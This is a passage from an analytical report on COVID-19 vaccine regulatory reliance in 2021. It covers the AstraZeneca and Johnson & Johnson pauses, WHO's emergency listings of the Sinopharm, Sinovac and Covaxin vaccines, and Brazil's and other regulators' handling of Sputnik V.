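
The EMA estimated at the time that vaccinating 100,000 people would also cause about one case of TTS, regardless of a country's infection rate. At the high infection rate, the vaccine is worth using if more than one in 2,840 infections would have been as bad as a case of TTS. At the low rate, the threshold is one in 180. The risk from infection is well above both thresholds for people in their seventies, but it is much less clear that it exceeds the low-rate threshold for healthy people in their twenties. A country with few infections and plenty of Pfizer vaccine could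 therefore reasonably stop giving AstraZeneca to young people, and a country with a large outbreak and no other vaccine could reasonably give it to every adult.

The method would work anywhere, but this analysis used European data. EMA's *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use* (2021) explains that the committee estimated benefits from European infection and hospital data, and risks from side effects reported to the European database. It could not analyse men and women separately because only some member states had sent that information. A relying state would have needed its own infection rate to choose a row of the table, and a country that tests few people does not know that rate. The analysis also appeared more than five weeks after the wave of pauses, too late for the governments that had to decide in March.

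### What the pause did in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

African governments had few alternatives to the AstraZeneca vaccine. By 15 March the continent had received 23.6 million vaccine doses, enough to cover 1.7 percent of its people, and 87 percent of the doses were AstraZeneca. Africa CDC convened its experts on 16 March and recommended that countries keep using the vaccine while monitoring for side effects. Medical Xpress' *WHO renews backing for AstraZeneca COVID jab* (2021) reported that the pauses still spread beyond Europe, to countries including Indonesia and Venezuela.

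The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) received 1.7 million AstraZeneca doses from COVAX on 2 March and planned to start vaccinating on 15 March. Those 11 European countries had suspended the vaccine by that day. The DRC postponed its launch because of the suspensions, according to Devex's *DRC to return 1.3M COVAX vaccine doses before expiry*.

Three days later the EMA confirmed its support for the vaccine, and Germany and Italy were using it again by 19 March. The Congolese government had copied the pause at once, but it did not begin its campaign until 19 April, a month after those countries resumed. The health minister was among the first to be vaccinated, in an effort to build confidence (Health Policy Watch's *DRC Finally Launches COVID-19 Vaccinations After Investigating Concerns About AstraZeneca*).

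The doses were due to expire in June, so the five-week postponement used up about a third of the time between the planned launch and expiry. The country gave back 1.3 million of them. SABC News, the South African public broadcaster, reported that Angola collected almost half a million and that others were to go to Ghana, Togo, Madagascar and the Central African Republic.

The pause was only partly to blame for this. WHO Africa attributed slow rollouts in several countries to problems with funding, planning and reaching remote places. Health Policy Watch also reported high vaccine hesitancy in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The country might not have used 1.7 million doses by June even if it had started on time. Other countries took many of the doses it returned, so the loss to the world was smaller than the loss to the Congolese.

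Still, avoiding clots did not justify the pause. If the country had given all 1.3 million returned doses as first doses, about 26 people would have developed TTS, based on the later estimated rate of 2 in 100,000. Those doses could have protected health workers and older people. It is hard to say how many of them died for lack of a vaccine, because nobody knows how fast the campaign would have gone.

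The best argument for pausing is that it protects trust. A government that keeps giving a vaccine while richer countries suspend it may seem to accept lower safety standards for its own people, and if the link to blood clots then proves real, as it did, the public may not believe the next reassurance. But pausing does not reliably protect trust. *Overview of the implementation of COVID-19 vaccination strategies and deployment plans* (2021), from the EU's disease control agency, ECDC, found that vaccine hesitancy had risen in 11 European countries by June, mostly over AstraZeneca. The survey cannot separate the effect of the pauses from the effect of the clots themselves.

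In March, WHO's safety committee recommended a middle course of continuing to vaccinate while teaching health workers and patients to recognise the symptoms. This was probably the best option for a country with one vaccine and a serious epidemic. Such a country would have been honest about the risk and helped doctors treat the few people affected.

### Johnson & Johnson: the pause and the Baltimore plant

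South Africa's switch to Johnson & Johnson soon exposed it to decisions by US health agencies. On 13 April they recommended pausing that vaccine after six reports of similar clots among nearly 7 million doses. South Africa suspended its study the same day and resumed it on 28 April, five days after the United States lifted its pause. Americans could still get Pfizer or Moderna in the meantime, but South Africa was using no other vaccine, so its vaccinations stopped.

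South Africa could not have measured the risk of clots from its own data. ICMRA and WHO later put the US rate at 2 to 3 cases per million doses. The South African study eventually vaccinated 479,768 health workers, according to the Mail & Guardian, and at that rate would have produced about one case. South Africa had to rely on an estimate from elsewhere, but it could have judged for itself whether a risk that small justified stopping its only vaccine.

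The factory problem was different because South Africa also lacked the facts. Emergent BioSolutions made the active ingredient for some Johnson & Johnson doses at a plant in Baltimore, where it was also producing AstraZeneca's vaccine. In April, according to HeraldLIVE's *300,000 J&J Covid vaccine doses will be used in SA* (2021), it emerged that ingredients from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated a Johnson & Johnson batch. The FDA stopped production at the plant that month after its inspectors found serious quality and sanitary problems.

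SAHPRA had registered the vaccine on 31 March, on condition that the factories followed good manufacturing practice. On 7 June SAHPRA (2021) explained that it relied on foreign regulators to check this, because nearly all the vaccines used in South Africa came from abroad. Agreements with these regulators, including the FDA, gave it confidential access to their inspection reports and test results, and it also relied on their testing of individual batches. The FDA was now investigating four more batches from Baltimore, and until it shared its reports, SAHPRA had "insufficient information" to approve any.

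South Africa had known about the problem for roughly two months but still did not know which doses it affected. SowetanLIVE's *J&J vaccine holdup endures as SA awaits information from US* (2021) reported that teachers and school staff were waiting for about 500,000 doses that they would have to use by 28 June. The agreement with the FDA gave SAHPRA access to the FDA's findings but no control over when the FDA would reach them.

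South Africa acted quickly once the FDA had decided. On 11 June the FDA authorized two batches of the ingredient and found several others unsuitable. On 13 June SAHPRA (2021) announced that it had reviewed the FDA's data and would refuse vaccine made from the unsuitable batches. According to SABC News, that ruled out 2 million doses waiting at the Aspen plant in Gqeberha. About 300,000 doses from the cleared batches could be shipped to South Africa, and Johnson & Johnson (2021) said a delivery would arrive on 17 June.

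Local infection rates mattered less here than they had for clots, because whether a batch is contaminated does not depend on where it is used. They still mattered for batches in doubt, since a country with a serious outbreak and few other vaccines might accept a small chance of a manufacturing fault that a well-supplied country would refuse. SAHPRA could not consider accepting such a risk before June, because it had no way to tell whether the chance was small.

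SAHPRA then refused further products from the Baltimore plant until its own inspectors had examined it. It joined an inspection with the EMA and Health Canada, in which the Canadians visited the site while the South Africans and Europeans took part remotely. In November SAHPRA (2021) announced that all three regulators had found the plant compliant. The joint inspection let SAHPRA examine the plant directly when it could not easily have sent its own team to Baltimore, but this came five months after it had needed the answers.

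## Sinopharm, Sinovac and Covaxin: WHO lists vaccines that neither the EMA nor the FDA had authorized

A state that doubted WHO's opinion of the Pfizer-BioNTech or AstraZeneca vaccine could compare it with the conclusions of the EMA or the British regulator. It had no such second opinion for three vaccines that WHO listed later in 2021, none of which the EMA or the FDA had authorized. Sinopharm and Sinovac made theirs in Beijing, and Bharat Biotech made Covaxin in Hyderabad. All three contain whole coronavirus grown in cells and killed with chemicals, a method that vaccine makers have used for decades.

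WHO used China's regulator as its regulator of reference for the two Beijing vaccines and India's for Covaxin. Neither was a stringent regulatory authority, so WHO had to do more of the assessment itself. WHO staff and evaluators from several national regulators examined the Chinese companies' files, sent each company two rounds of clinical questions and inspected both factories. They had no earlier review by a stringent regulator that might have caught problems they missed.

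Many countries authorized these vaccines before WHO listed them, so for them WHO's review was a check on a decision they had already made. By the end of April 2021, 45 countries and territories had authorized Sinopharm's vaccine and health workers had given more than 65 million doses, according to WHO's *Evidence Assessment* (2021) of that vaccine. The matching *Evidence Assessment* (2021) for Sinovac reports authorization in 32 countries and 260 million doses distributed. Some of these countries had hosted the trials, but others probably had little evidence beyond the company's application and China's approval. Al Jazeera's *WHO approves emergency use of China's Sinopharm COVID vaccine* reported that Sinopharm had released very little public data apart from its efficacy figures.

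### One Sinopharm trial with few older people

The evidence for Sinopharm's Beijing vaccine came mainly from a trial in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Egypt and Jordan. The trial enrolled about 45,000 healthy adults and split them equally among the Beijing vaccine, a second experimental vaccine, which came from Wuhan, and a placebo.

WHO's reviewers received two interim analyses of the trial. The earlier one used data up to the end of October 2020, when the median follow-up was 35 days. The reviewers considered this too short, according to *Recomendación para una lista de uso de emergencia de COVID-19 Vacuna BIBP*, the Spanish version of WHO's assessment, which Peru's regulator posted on its website. China authorized the vaccine on 31 December 2020, the same day that the safety data for the later analysis ended, so its regulator probably relied on the earlier analysis.

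By the later analysis, median follow-up had reached 112 days, longer than the two months available when WHO listed the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Symptomatic COVID-19 had developed in 21 of 13,765 vaccinated people and 95 of 13,765 placebo recipients, an efficacy of 78.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval 64.9 to 86.3).

This was a good result for the people in the trial, but about 85 percent of them were men. Only 209 vaccinated participants were 60 or over, and nobody of that age caught COVID-19 in either group, so the trial could not show whether the vaccine protected people that age. The trial also provided little evidence on severe disease, with two cases in the placebo group and none among the vaccinated.

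WHO's reviewers also found that some batches contained less antigen (the viral material that provokes the immune response) than the fixed amount declared on the label. They asked the company to print a range instead and to show that a dose at the bottom of the range would still work.

### Three Sinovac trials with three different results

Sinovac had results from three countries, which WHO's *Recommendation for an Emergency Use Listing of COVID-19 Vaccine (Vero Cell), Inactivated* (2021) sets out.

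| Trial | Participants | Cases, vaccine group | Cases, placebo group | Efficacy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Health workers | 85 of 4,953 | 168 of 4,870 | 51% (36 to 62) |
| Indonesia | General population | 7 of 798 | 18 of 804 | 65% (19 to 85) |
| Turkey | General population, about 10% health workers | 9 of 6,559 | 32 of 3,471 | 84% (65 to 92) |

The Brazilian trial was the most informative because it had by far the most cases. Its efficacy estimate was barely above the recommended minimum of 50 percent for emergency use, and the true efficacy could have been well below that. The trial still met its test for success, which only required the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 30 percent.

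WHO's reviewers said the reasons for the differences between the trials were unclear. The Brazilian trial may have picked up milder illness, because its participants were treating COVID-19 patients and may have been quick to get tested. Only 6 percent of the cases in its placebo group needed hospital care, compared with 19 percent in Turkey. The vaccine did much better against serious illness. None of the vaccinated participants in Brazil or Turkey went to hospital with COVID-19, while 10 people on placebo did in Brazil and 6 in Turkey.

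Sinovac may also have weakened its results by giving the doses two weeks apart in its main trials. Its early studies had found a stronger antibody response with a four-week gap, but it chose the shorter one so that people would be immunized sooner. In Brazil, efficacy was 62 percent among participants who happened to wait at least three weeks between doses and 49 percent among the rest. The numbers were too small to be sure that the gap made the difference.

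The Turkish result was the most impressive and the hardest to check. Sinovac at first sent WHO very little about that trial. When WHO asked for more, it received a draft manuscript that had not been peer reviewed.

Better evidence came from Chile, where researchers independent of Sinovac followed 10.2 million people in the public health system. They estimated that the vaccine prevented 66 percent of symptomatic cases, 87 percent of hospital admissions and 86 percent of deaths, with similar figures for people aged 60 and over. The study was possible only because Chile had started using the vaccine before WHO listed it, so states that waited for WHO in 2021 were also relying on evidence from countries that had started earlier.

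### How confident WHO's advisers were

The Technical Advisory Group advises WHO on whether to list a vaccine, while the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE) advises on who should receive it. In March 2021, SAGE said that both Chinese vaccines showed good efficacy but that it needed more data (Medical Xpress, *WHO experts say Chinese jabs show 'safety', but data lacking*, 2021). For SAGE's meeting on 29 April, its working group rated its confidence in each main claim about the vaccines.

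| Claim | Sinopharm | Sinovac |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents COVID-19 at ages 18–59 | High | High |
| Low risk of serious side effects at ages 18–59 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Prevents COVID-19 at 60 and over | Low | Moderate |
| Low risk of serious side effects at 60 and over | Very low | Low |
| Prevents COVID-19 in people with other health conditions | Very low | Moderate |
| Low risk of serious side effects in people with other health conditions | Very low | Low |

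These ratings describe how strong the evidence is, not how dangerous a vaccine is. Insurance Journal (2021) carried a Reuters report on the "very low confidence" in Sinopharm's safety data, which readers could easily have taken to mean that the vaccine was harmful. Jin Dong-yan, a scientist at the University of Hong Kong, told the South China Morning Post that the problem was a lack of data to rule out side effects in older people, not any sign that the rate of side effects was high.

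Confidence was so low because Sinopharm's studies had given the vaccine to only 546 people aged 60 or over. None of them had a serious adverse event, but by a rough calculation, the studies could still have missed a serious side effect that struck 1 in 180 older people. People of that age in China had received 1.1 million doses, and only 79 of them had reported possible side effects. This was reassuring, but the system relied on doctors and patients to come forward.

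WHO's two committees then gave different advice about age. The Technical Advisory Group recommended listing both vaccines only for people aged 18 to 59, while SAGE recommended them for all adults. According to Health Policy Watch, SAGE's chair, Alejandro Cravioto, said there was "no reason to think that the vaccine would behave differently" in older people, many of whom were already receiving it.

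Both positions were reasonable. The Technical Advisory Group was judging what the company had proved, while SAGE was deciding whether to withhold a probably useful vaccine from the people most likely to die of COVID-19. But a health ministry that read only one of the two documents could have misunderstood what WHO had concluded.

Later evidence justified some of the caution about older people. A Brazilian study of people aged 70 and over, posted on 21 May, estimated that Sinovac's vaccine was 42 percent effective against symptomatic COVID-19. Effectiveness fell from 62 percent at ages 70–74 to 28 percent at 80 and over. SAGE had met three weeks before the study was posted, and had based its moderate confidence in the vaccine for older people largely on data from Chile. WHO's listing reviewers saw the Brazilian figures and cited their conflict with the Chilean data as a reason to ask for more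 evidence.

There were also early signs that protection would fade. In one Sinovac study of people aged 60 and over, only 17 percent of those who had received the standard dose had detectable neutralizing antibodies six months later. WHO's reviewers concluded that a booster might be necessary. In October 2021 SAGE recommended a third dose for people aged 60 and over who had received either Chinese vaccine. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Experts Recommend Third Booster to Supplement Chinese Vaccines* noted that SAGE carefully avoided calling third doses "boosters" and treated them as part of the initial course, which made sense if two doses had never been quite enough for this age group.

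According to WHO, SAGE received further data on Sinopharm covering older people, other health conditions and the duration of protection only in January 2022, eight months after the listing. WHO eventually dropped the vaccine's upper age limit. Its status table of 21 May 2024 lists Sinopharm for people aged 3 and older, but Sinovac still only for those aged 3 to 59 (WHO (2024)).

### What inspectors found in Beijing

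In February 2021 WHO and South African experts spent several days at each of the two Beijing factories while Chinese officials observed. They found five major deficiencies at each site, covering 41 issues at Sinopharm and 48 at Sinovac, but no critical ones. At Sinopharm, they reported contamination risks throughout manufacturing and poor clothing and conduct among staff in sterile rooms. Sinovac had not fully validated the filtration step that keeps its vaccine sterile, and its records were poor.

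Regulators in China and other countries had already granted both vaccines conditional approval when the inspectors arrived. Most of the other countries probably could not have sent a team to Beijing during the pandemic. This is the best evidence that WHO's review added something the national approvals lacked.

WHO accepted Sinopharm's corrections on 8 April and Sinovac's on 28 April. Its inspectors had reviewed what the companies had done and promised to do, and planned to return within 12 months to check that the improvements had lasted. Until then, a country that relied on the listings was also trusting the companies to keep their promises.

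WHO's reviewers also made smaller corrections. Sinovac wanted a shelf life of 24 months, but WHO allowed 12 because the stability data did not extend beyond that. The company also proposed prefilled syringes that had no mechanism to prevent reuse. Reusing syringes can spread blood-borne disease in clinics short of supplies. Sinovac withdrew the syringes from its offer to COVAX and UN agencies and supplied vials instead.

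### Covaxin: listed in November, suspended in April

Bharat Biotech developed Covaxin with India's medical research agency. India's regulator authorized it in January 2021, while a large phase 3 trial was still testing whether it prevented disease, according to DCVMN, an association of vaccine manufacturers in developing countries (*Bharat's COVID-19 vaccine has been granted Emergency Use Listing*, 2021).

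The trial later measured efficacy at 78 percent against COVID-19 of any severity, and DCVMN reports 65 percent against the Delta variant. The risky decision turned out well, but that does not make it sound. India gave more than 110 million doses, and if the trial had failed, many people would have believed they were protected when they were not.

Brazil's regulator objected to Bharat Biotech's Hyderabad plant rather than to the Covaxin trial. In March 2021 it refused the plant a certificate of good manufacturing practice, after the company had applied to supply Covaxin to Brazil. When WHO also found manufacturing problems a year later, the Indian news site The Wire Science recalled Brazil's objections.

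WHO's review of Covaxin was slow. Bharat Biotech first met WHO officials about the listing on 23 June 2021, according to *WHO Approves Emergency Use Listing For Covaxin, 5 Months After 1st Meet* (Sutaria, 2021). The Technical Advisory Group considered the vaccine at three meetings and asked for additional data. WHO listed it on 3 November, 19 weeks after the June meeting. Fortune (2021) reported that the wait had added to the controversy around the vaccine. According to NDTV, WHO's advisers concluded that the vaccine's benefits far outweighed its risks and that it could be used worldwide.

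But The Wire reported that WHO first inspected the facilities that made Covaxin on site in March 2022, more than four months after the listing. It is unclear why WHO visited the Beijing factories before listing their vaccines but did not visit the Hyderabad plant before listing Covaxin, especially since Brazil's refusal had given it a specific reason to inspect.

The inspection ran from 14 to 22 March and found deficiencies in manufacturing practice. On 2 April WHO confirmed that it had suspended the supply of Covaxin through UN agencies. WHO's *Suspension of supply of COVID-19 vaccine (COVAXIN®)* (2022) advised countries already using the vaccine to "take action as appropriate". Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO suspends supply of COVID-19 vaccine (Covaxin)* (2022) reported that Bharat Biotech had stopped production for export and promised to give WHO and India's regulator a plan to correct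 the deficiencies.

It is hard to establish what those countries did next. The suspension applied to UN purchases and left national authorizations in place, so each government had to decide whether to use the doses it had. WHO said that its assessment of the vaccine's risks and benefits had not changed, according to Rediff (2022), which was a reason to keep using existing stock. But The Wire reported that WHO never described the specific violations, even when The Wire asked. Without those details, a regulator could not tell whether the faults affected the doses in its warehouses.

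After the Baltimore contamination, South Africa eventually learned which batches to refuse. The countries using Covaxin heard about the problem soon after the inspection, but the public notice contained almost nothing they could act on. Some countries may have received more information confidentially.

WHO removed Covaxin from its list on 26 April 2024, and its status table still marked the vaccine as suspended the following month. WHO also delisted both versions of the AstraZeneca vaccine that spring, so the removal is not evidence of a further fault in Covaxin.

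### Wider supply or a lower bar?

The first argument for these listings is that COVAX was short of doses in spring 2021 and could supply only vaccines that WHO had listed. When WHO listed Sinopharm, Mariângela Simão, its assistant director-general for access to health products, said the vaccine could speed up access for countries trying to protect health workers and people at risk (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2021)). All three vaccines can be stored in an ordinary refrigerator. Sinopharm's was the first COVID-19 vaccine whose vials carried a sticker that changes colour with heat, so health workers could see whether a dose had spoiled, according to UN News' *WHO approves Chinese COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use*.

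More countries authorized Sinopharm after the WHO listing. Thailand did so on 28 May 2021, three weeks later, according to Suphap and colleagues. The manufacturer, Beijing Institute of Biological Products, later counted 119 countries, regions and international organizations, up from 45 countries and territories in April 2021. Nobody has shown how many of the additions were due to WHO. Some countries' travel rules rejected these vaccines even after WHO listed them.

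The other argument for the listings is that millions of people were already receiving the vaccines based on claims that few outsiders had checked. WHO obtained and published trial results that Sinopharm had largely kept to itself, and made both Chinese companies fix problems at their factories. It was also willing to withhold a listing, as it did when Russia's application for Sputnik V failed.

WHO's formal standard was the same for every vaccine, but critics could argue that it accepted weaker evidence than rich countries would have. When WHO listed Sinovac, the vaccine's main trial had shown about 51 percent efficacy. Both Chinese vaccines were listed with almost no trial data on older people, though AstraZeneca's trials had left a similar gap. A vaccine that halved symptomatic illness and probably prevented most deaths could still meet WHO's standard in a country that had no other vaccine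 to give.

The stronger criticism is that a listing hid these differences. WHO gave the same status to a vaccine with 95 percent efficacy in its main trial and to one with 51 percent. When WHO listed Sinovac, it told countries they had "the assurance that it meets international standards for safety, efficacy and manufacturing" (WHO). An official who read only the announcement would not have learned that the advisers had low confidence in the safety data for older people, or that inspectors had found 48 major issues at the factory.

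WHO published most of this information, but some of it came late. SAGE's ratings were available around the time of the decisions, and WHO's *Annexes to the recommendations for use of the Sinovac-CoronaVac vaccine against COVID-19* (2021) appeared on 24 May, a week before that vaccine was listed. The published versions of the full assessments, which describe the inspections, are dated about four weeks after each listing. Regulators with access to WHO's confidential files could have seen the evidence sooner.

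For the two Chinese vaccines, WHO's review was better than most of the earlier national approvals, provided that the state relying on it read the review and not just the listing decision. The case is weaker for Covaxin, because WHO inspected the factory only after announcing that the vaccine met its standards.

The Philippines was one country that looked beyond the WHO listing. In December 2021 its Health Technology Assessment Council (2021), which advises the government on which vaccines to pay for, assessed Sinopharm itself. The council had high certainty that the vaccine prevented symptomatic COVID-19 but low certainty about its effect on severe disease. It also assessed Covaxin that month, a few weeks after WHO had listed it. For both vaccines, the council considered matters that WHO had left to governments, such as the cost to the country and to households.

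## Sputnik V: authorization without a WHO listing

WHO reviewed and listed the Chinese and Indian vaccines after many countries had approved them, but it never listed Russia's Sputnik V. Countries that used Sputnik V had to rely on Russia's approval, the developer's data or one another. By late April 2021, 61 countries had approved it, according to Axios' *Brazil rejects Russia's Sputnik V vaccine, citing safety concerns* (2021).

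Russia's Ministry of Health registered Sputnik V, which the ministry's own Gamaleya Institute in Moscow had developed. The Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a state fund, sold it abroad. Russia was an awkward reference evaluator because the government that approved the vaccine had also developed it and stood to gain from exporting it.

### Approval before the main trial

Russia registered Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, before the phase 3 trial had started, as the review *Current State of the First COVID-19 Vaccines* notes. The evidence came from two trials with 38 participants each. Gamaleya's scientists published the results three weeks after the announcement, according to another review, *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies*.

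In February 2021, The Lancet published interim phase 3 results for Sputnik V. From 21 days after the first dose, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people had developed COVID-19, compared with 62 of 4,902 who received a placebo. *A Comprehensive Review about the Molecular Structure of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* repeats these figures. Efficacy was 91.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 85.6 to 95.2), close to the Pfizer-BioNTech result.

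Some statisticians doubted the data. In May 2021 a group from five countries, including Russia, wrote to The Lancet about inconsistent numbers and about efficacy that was implausibly similar in every age group. With only 16 cases among the vaccinated, each age group would have had just a few, so efficacy should have varied between them by chance. Gamaleya's scientists replied that the inconsistencies were typing errors and that regulators had received all the data they needed. In June 2022 a second group argued that such uniform results would be very unlikely in a genuine trial, and asked for individual participants' records. Neither group of critics proved that anyone had invented data. A regulator could have used those records to check, but Brazil's regulator, for example, never received the trial database.

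### The stalled WHO application

RDIF applied for a WHO listing, and WHO inspected the four factories in the application. WHO's *Summary Report of Preliminary Inspection Findings* (2021), dated 23 June, covers a plant in Ufa that filled vials with the vaccine. Inspectors had found six problems there between 31 May and 4 June. They were concerned about test data integrity, batch traceability and the sterility of the filling process, according to Daily Sabah. *WHO Finds Production Infringements at Sputnik V Manufacturer* (Cordell and Sauer, 2021) also reports concerns about cross-contamination.

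The plant's owner replied that it had fixed the filling lines and that the findings did not concern the vaccine's safety or efficacy, according to ARY News' *WHO review finds issues with one Russian Sputnik V manufacturing plant* (2021). The second claim is hard to accept because a well-designed vaccine can still harm people if its vials are not sterile.

In September a regional WHO official, Jarbas Barbosa, said WHO had suspended the process because the plant did not follow good manufacturing practice, as The Moscow Times (2021) reported. That autumn WHO also said that legal paperwork and some data were still missing. It planned another inspection for March 2022 but postponed it after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States then sanctioned RDIF, which damaged the vaccine's commercial prospects. As of 2025 the application was apparently still open.

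### Brazil looks for an evaluation it can rely on

In March and April 2021, ten Brazilian states asked the national regulator, Anvisa, for permission to import about 29.6 million doses of Sputnik V in total. They applied under a new law that allowed imports of vaccines Anvisa had not approved if one of several named foreign authorities, including Russia's, had authorized them. If the states supplied the foreign authority's evaluation report, Anvisa had seven working days to decide whether it showed that the vaccine met international standards. Without a report, Anvisa had up to 30 days.

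The states had no report. Alex Machado Campos, the Anvisa director who drafted the decision, explains in *Voto nº 120/2021/SEI/DIRE5/ANVISA* (2021) that Anvisa then asked every authority that had approved Sputnik V for its evaluation. Russia gave no conclusive answer. Mexico and Angola said their files were confidential, and the Philippines had authorized the vaccine without writing an evaluation report. Only Argentina sent a document, which summarized a visit to Moscow and the company's claims but did not include the Argentine regulator's own conclusions. Anvisa concluded that it already knew more about the vaccine than Argentina did.

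At least 23 of the countries that had authorized Sputnik V were not yet using it. WHO's global database contained only 367 reports of side effects after Sputnik V, out of more than 440,000 for all COVID-19 vaccines. The long list of approvals therefore gave Brazil almost no usable evidence.

Anvisa had the developer's technical file because a Brazilian company had separately applied to supply locally made doses. Anvisa's most publicized objection concerned adenoviruses that could reproduce. Sputnik V uses two adenoviruses, a type of virus that usually causes mild colds, to carry a coronavirus gene into the body, one in each dose. Gamaleya had removed a gene that they need to reproduce. But the factory grows them in human cells that contain the missing gene, and occasionally a virus picks it up and can reproduce again.

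The developer's specification allowed up to 1,000 of these replicating viruses per dose. Anvisa compared this with US guidance for gene therapy, which implies a limit of about three per dose. The developer had not studied where such viruses would travel in the body, how long they would survive or whether they were especially dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

Anvisa also had more ordinary objections. The company had analysed the active substance from only one development batch, and Anvisa considered even those tests insufficient. The company also had not shown that the vaccine made in its large factories matched the one used in the trial. The trial report did not explain how doctors had identified COVID-19 cases. It also gave no safety results by age and described no special monitoring for blood clots, which regulators were by then investigating in similar vaccines.

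Anvisa sent five inspectors to Russia in April. They asked to see Gamaleya's laboratory because Gamaleya tested the quality of all the finished vaccine, but RDIF told them there was not enough time to arrange permits. On 26 April all five Anvisa directors voted to refuse the imports, although COVID-19 was killing around 2,500 Brazilians a day, according to BuzzFeed News.

### The rebuttal and the limited permission

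RDIF said that nobody had ever found replicating adenoviruses in the vaccine (ClickOnDetroit, *Brazil regulator rejects Sputnik vaccine; Russia cries foul*, 2021). The developers described a four-stage purification process that included checks for such viruses, and called the refusal political (Brasil de Fato). They also said they were suing Anvisa (Meyer, *Sputnik V backers sue Brazilian health watchdog over criticism of Russian jab*, 2021). They complained that it had made misleading statements "without having tested the actual Sputnik V vaccine" (The Moscow Times, 2021).

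Sputnik V's backers had a point about the testing. Campos wrote that the vaccine contained replicating viruses, but his decision includes no count from an actual batch, and a limit of 1,000 does not mean that any dose contained that many. Even without the concern about replicating viruses, Anvisa would have had good reason to refuse. The company had not shown that its factories were making the vaccine it had tested, and RDIF had kept the inspectors out of the laboratory where they could have answered some of their questions.

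The Russian evaluation report finally arrived on 21 May. According to Campos (2021), in *Voto nº 163/2021/SEI/DIRE5/ANVISA*, Russia had cut the limit from 1,000 replicating viruses per dose to 50 and said that two laboratories had found none. The new limit was still about 15 times the US figure. The report cited American recommendations that allowed up to 1,000, but Anvisa's staff could not find them.

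According to the report, Russian inspectors also visited the Ufa plant on 26 March and another factory, Generium, in February, and made no criticisms. Anvisa's own team found critical deficiencies when it visited the two plants between 19 and 23 April. WHO found its six problems at Ufa about six weeks later. This is strong evidence that Russia's factory inspections were not a sound basis for reliance. A regulator that had only the Russian findings would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

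On 4 June, Anvisa's board voted 4–1 to allow imports of Sputnik V with conditions (Arab News, *Brazil’s Anvisa approves Russian Sputnik V vaccine, with conditions*, 2021). Each state could import only enough for 1 percent of its population (TASS, *Brazilian watchdog approves imports, use of Sputnik V*, 2021). Six states that had asked for about 26.5 million doses got permission for 928,000. Later that month, Anvisa allowed seven more states to import another 592,000 doses on the same terms (The Rio Times).

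Anvisa's staff had proposed that a Brazilian laboratory check every batch for replicating viruses, and that the states study how well the vaccine worked. They also wanted the states to tell the public that Anvisa had not assessed the vaccine's quality, safety or efficacy. The states had already offered to run the study and have the batches tested. Limited use on these terms was a reasonable compromise, because it could produce the missing evidence while exposing few people to the risk.

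### Slovakia and South Africa

Slovakia's medicines regulator said it could not recommend Sputnik V because Gamaleya had not supplied about 80 percent of the necessary information. According to Campos, who relied partly on the Slovak newspaper Denník N, the regulator also found that the doses delivered to Slovakia differed from those in the Lancet trial and from the version the EMA was reviewing. It reportedly said that the vaccines used in more than 40 countries shared only the name.

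The developers disputed this, and Campos's account is second-hand. But if the Slovak regulator was right, relying on other countries' approvals made little sense, because those countries might have approved a different product. Anvisa had also been unable to rule this out.

South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, declined to approve Sputnik V in October 2021. It had asked for evidence that the vaccine was safe where HIV was common, and did not consider the answer adequate. Sputnik V's second dose uses an adenovirus called Ad5. Years earlier, researchers had stopped trials of an experimental HIV vaccine that also used Ad5, and some vaccinated men later proved more likely to catch HIV. Four AIDS researchers raised this risk for COVID-19 vaccines in a letter to The Lancet in October 2020, BuzzFeed News reported.

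Nobody had shown that Sputnik V itself increased the risk of HIV, but South Africa has more people living with HIV than any other country, so even a small increase could have done great harm. By then the country was also using the Pfizer vaccine and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which uses the same type of adenovirus as Sputnik V's first dose and no Ad5. A country with little HIV and no other vaccine could reasonably have decided differently.

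### Why these regulators could refuse

Access to data made the biggest difference in Brazil, where the regulator, Anvisa, had the developer's file, could send inspectors to Russia and had agreements to receive confidential reports from WHO and the EMA. Many other regulators had little more than a Russian certificate and a journal article.

Anvisa also had the authority to act on what it found. Argentina's regulator had sent a team to Moscow too, but it could only advise the health ministry, which made the decision. In Brazil, Anvisa's directors made the decision in a public meeting and gave their reasons in writing. This probably helped them withstand pressure from state governors and RDIF. In the Czech Republic, the pressure came from the president, who condemned his health minister for not approving Sputnik V, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

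Brazil had also approved the Pfizer, Sinovac and Johnson & Johnson vaccines and two versions of AstraZeneca's. It was still short of doses, so more people may have died because of the refusal. The number is hard to estimate because the states might not have received the doses they ordered. Bolivia had a contract for 5.2 million doses by May but had received only about 40,000 by late April. Paraguay had received 24,000 of the million it had bought.

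### The case for accepting

Hungary authorized Sputnik V in January 2021, before the phase 3 results were public. As an EU member it could have waited for the EMA, but the EMA was still having trouble getting technical information in April and never authorized the vaccine. Hungary was also the first EU country to use Sinopharm's vaccine. A government decree that January let a vaccine skip the national regulator's examination if at least a million people worldwide had received it. This was a poor substitute for an evaluation, because a million vaccinations are little evidence of safety if nobody follows up the people who had them.

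Later studies nevertheless supported Hungary's choice of Sputnik V. A Hungarian study covering January to June 2021 estimated that two doses were 86 percent effective against infection and 98 percent against death. In Mexico, a study of 793,487 vaccinated adults estimated that Sputnik V was 79 percent effective against infection and 88 percent against death, almost the same as Covishield. Both studies were observational, so differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people may have affected the results. But they were done in different countries and did not depend on the disputed Lancet data.

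Campos had argued in April that Hungary's high infection and death rates counted against its reliance on Russian and Chinese vaccines. Those rates were weak evidence, since Hungary was vaccinating people during a severe wave.

Argentina had the best case for accepting the vaccine early. It began its campaign with Sputnik V on 29 December 2020, and by 9 April 2021, 3.4 million of the 5.5 million doses the country had given were Sputnik V. If Argentina had waited for a WHO listing, most of the people who received the vaccine would probably have remained unvaccinated through that period.

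Argentina also published regular safety reports, which most other countries using the vaccine did not. In April Anvisa's staff noted with concern that Sputnik V accounted for 57 percent of Argentina's doses but 92 percent of its reported side effects. By June Campos had newer Argentine figures showing that 99 percent of reported reactions were mild or moderate, and he cited them to support letting Brazil import the vaccine.

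## Travel rules that rejected WHO-listed vaccines

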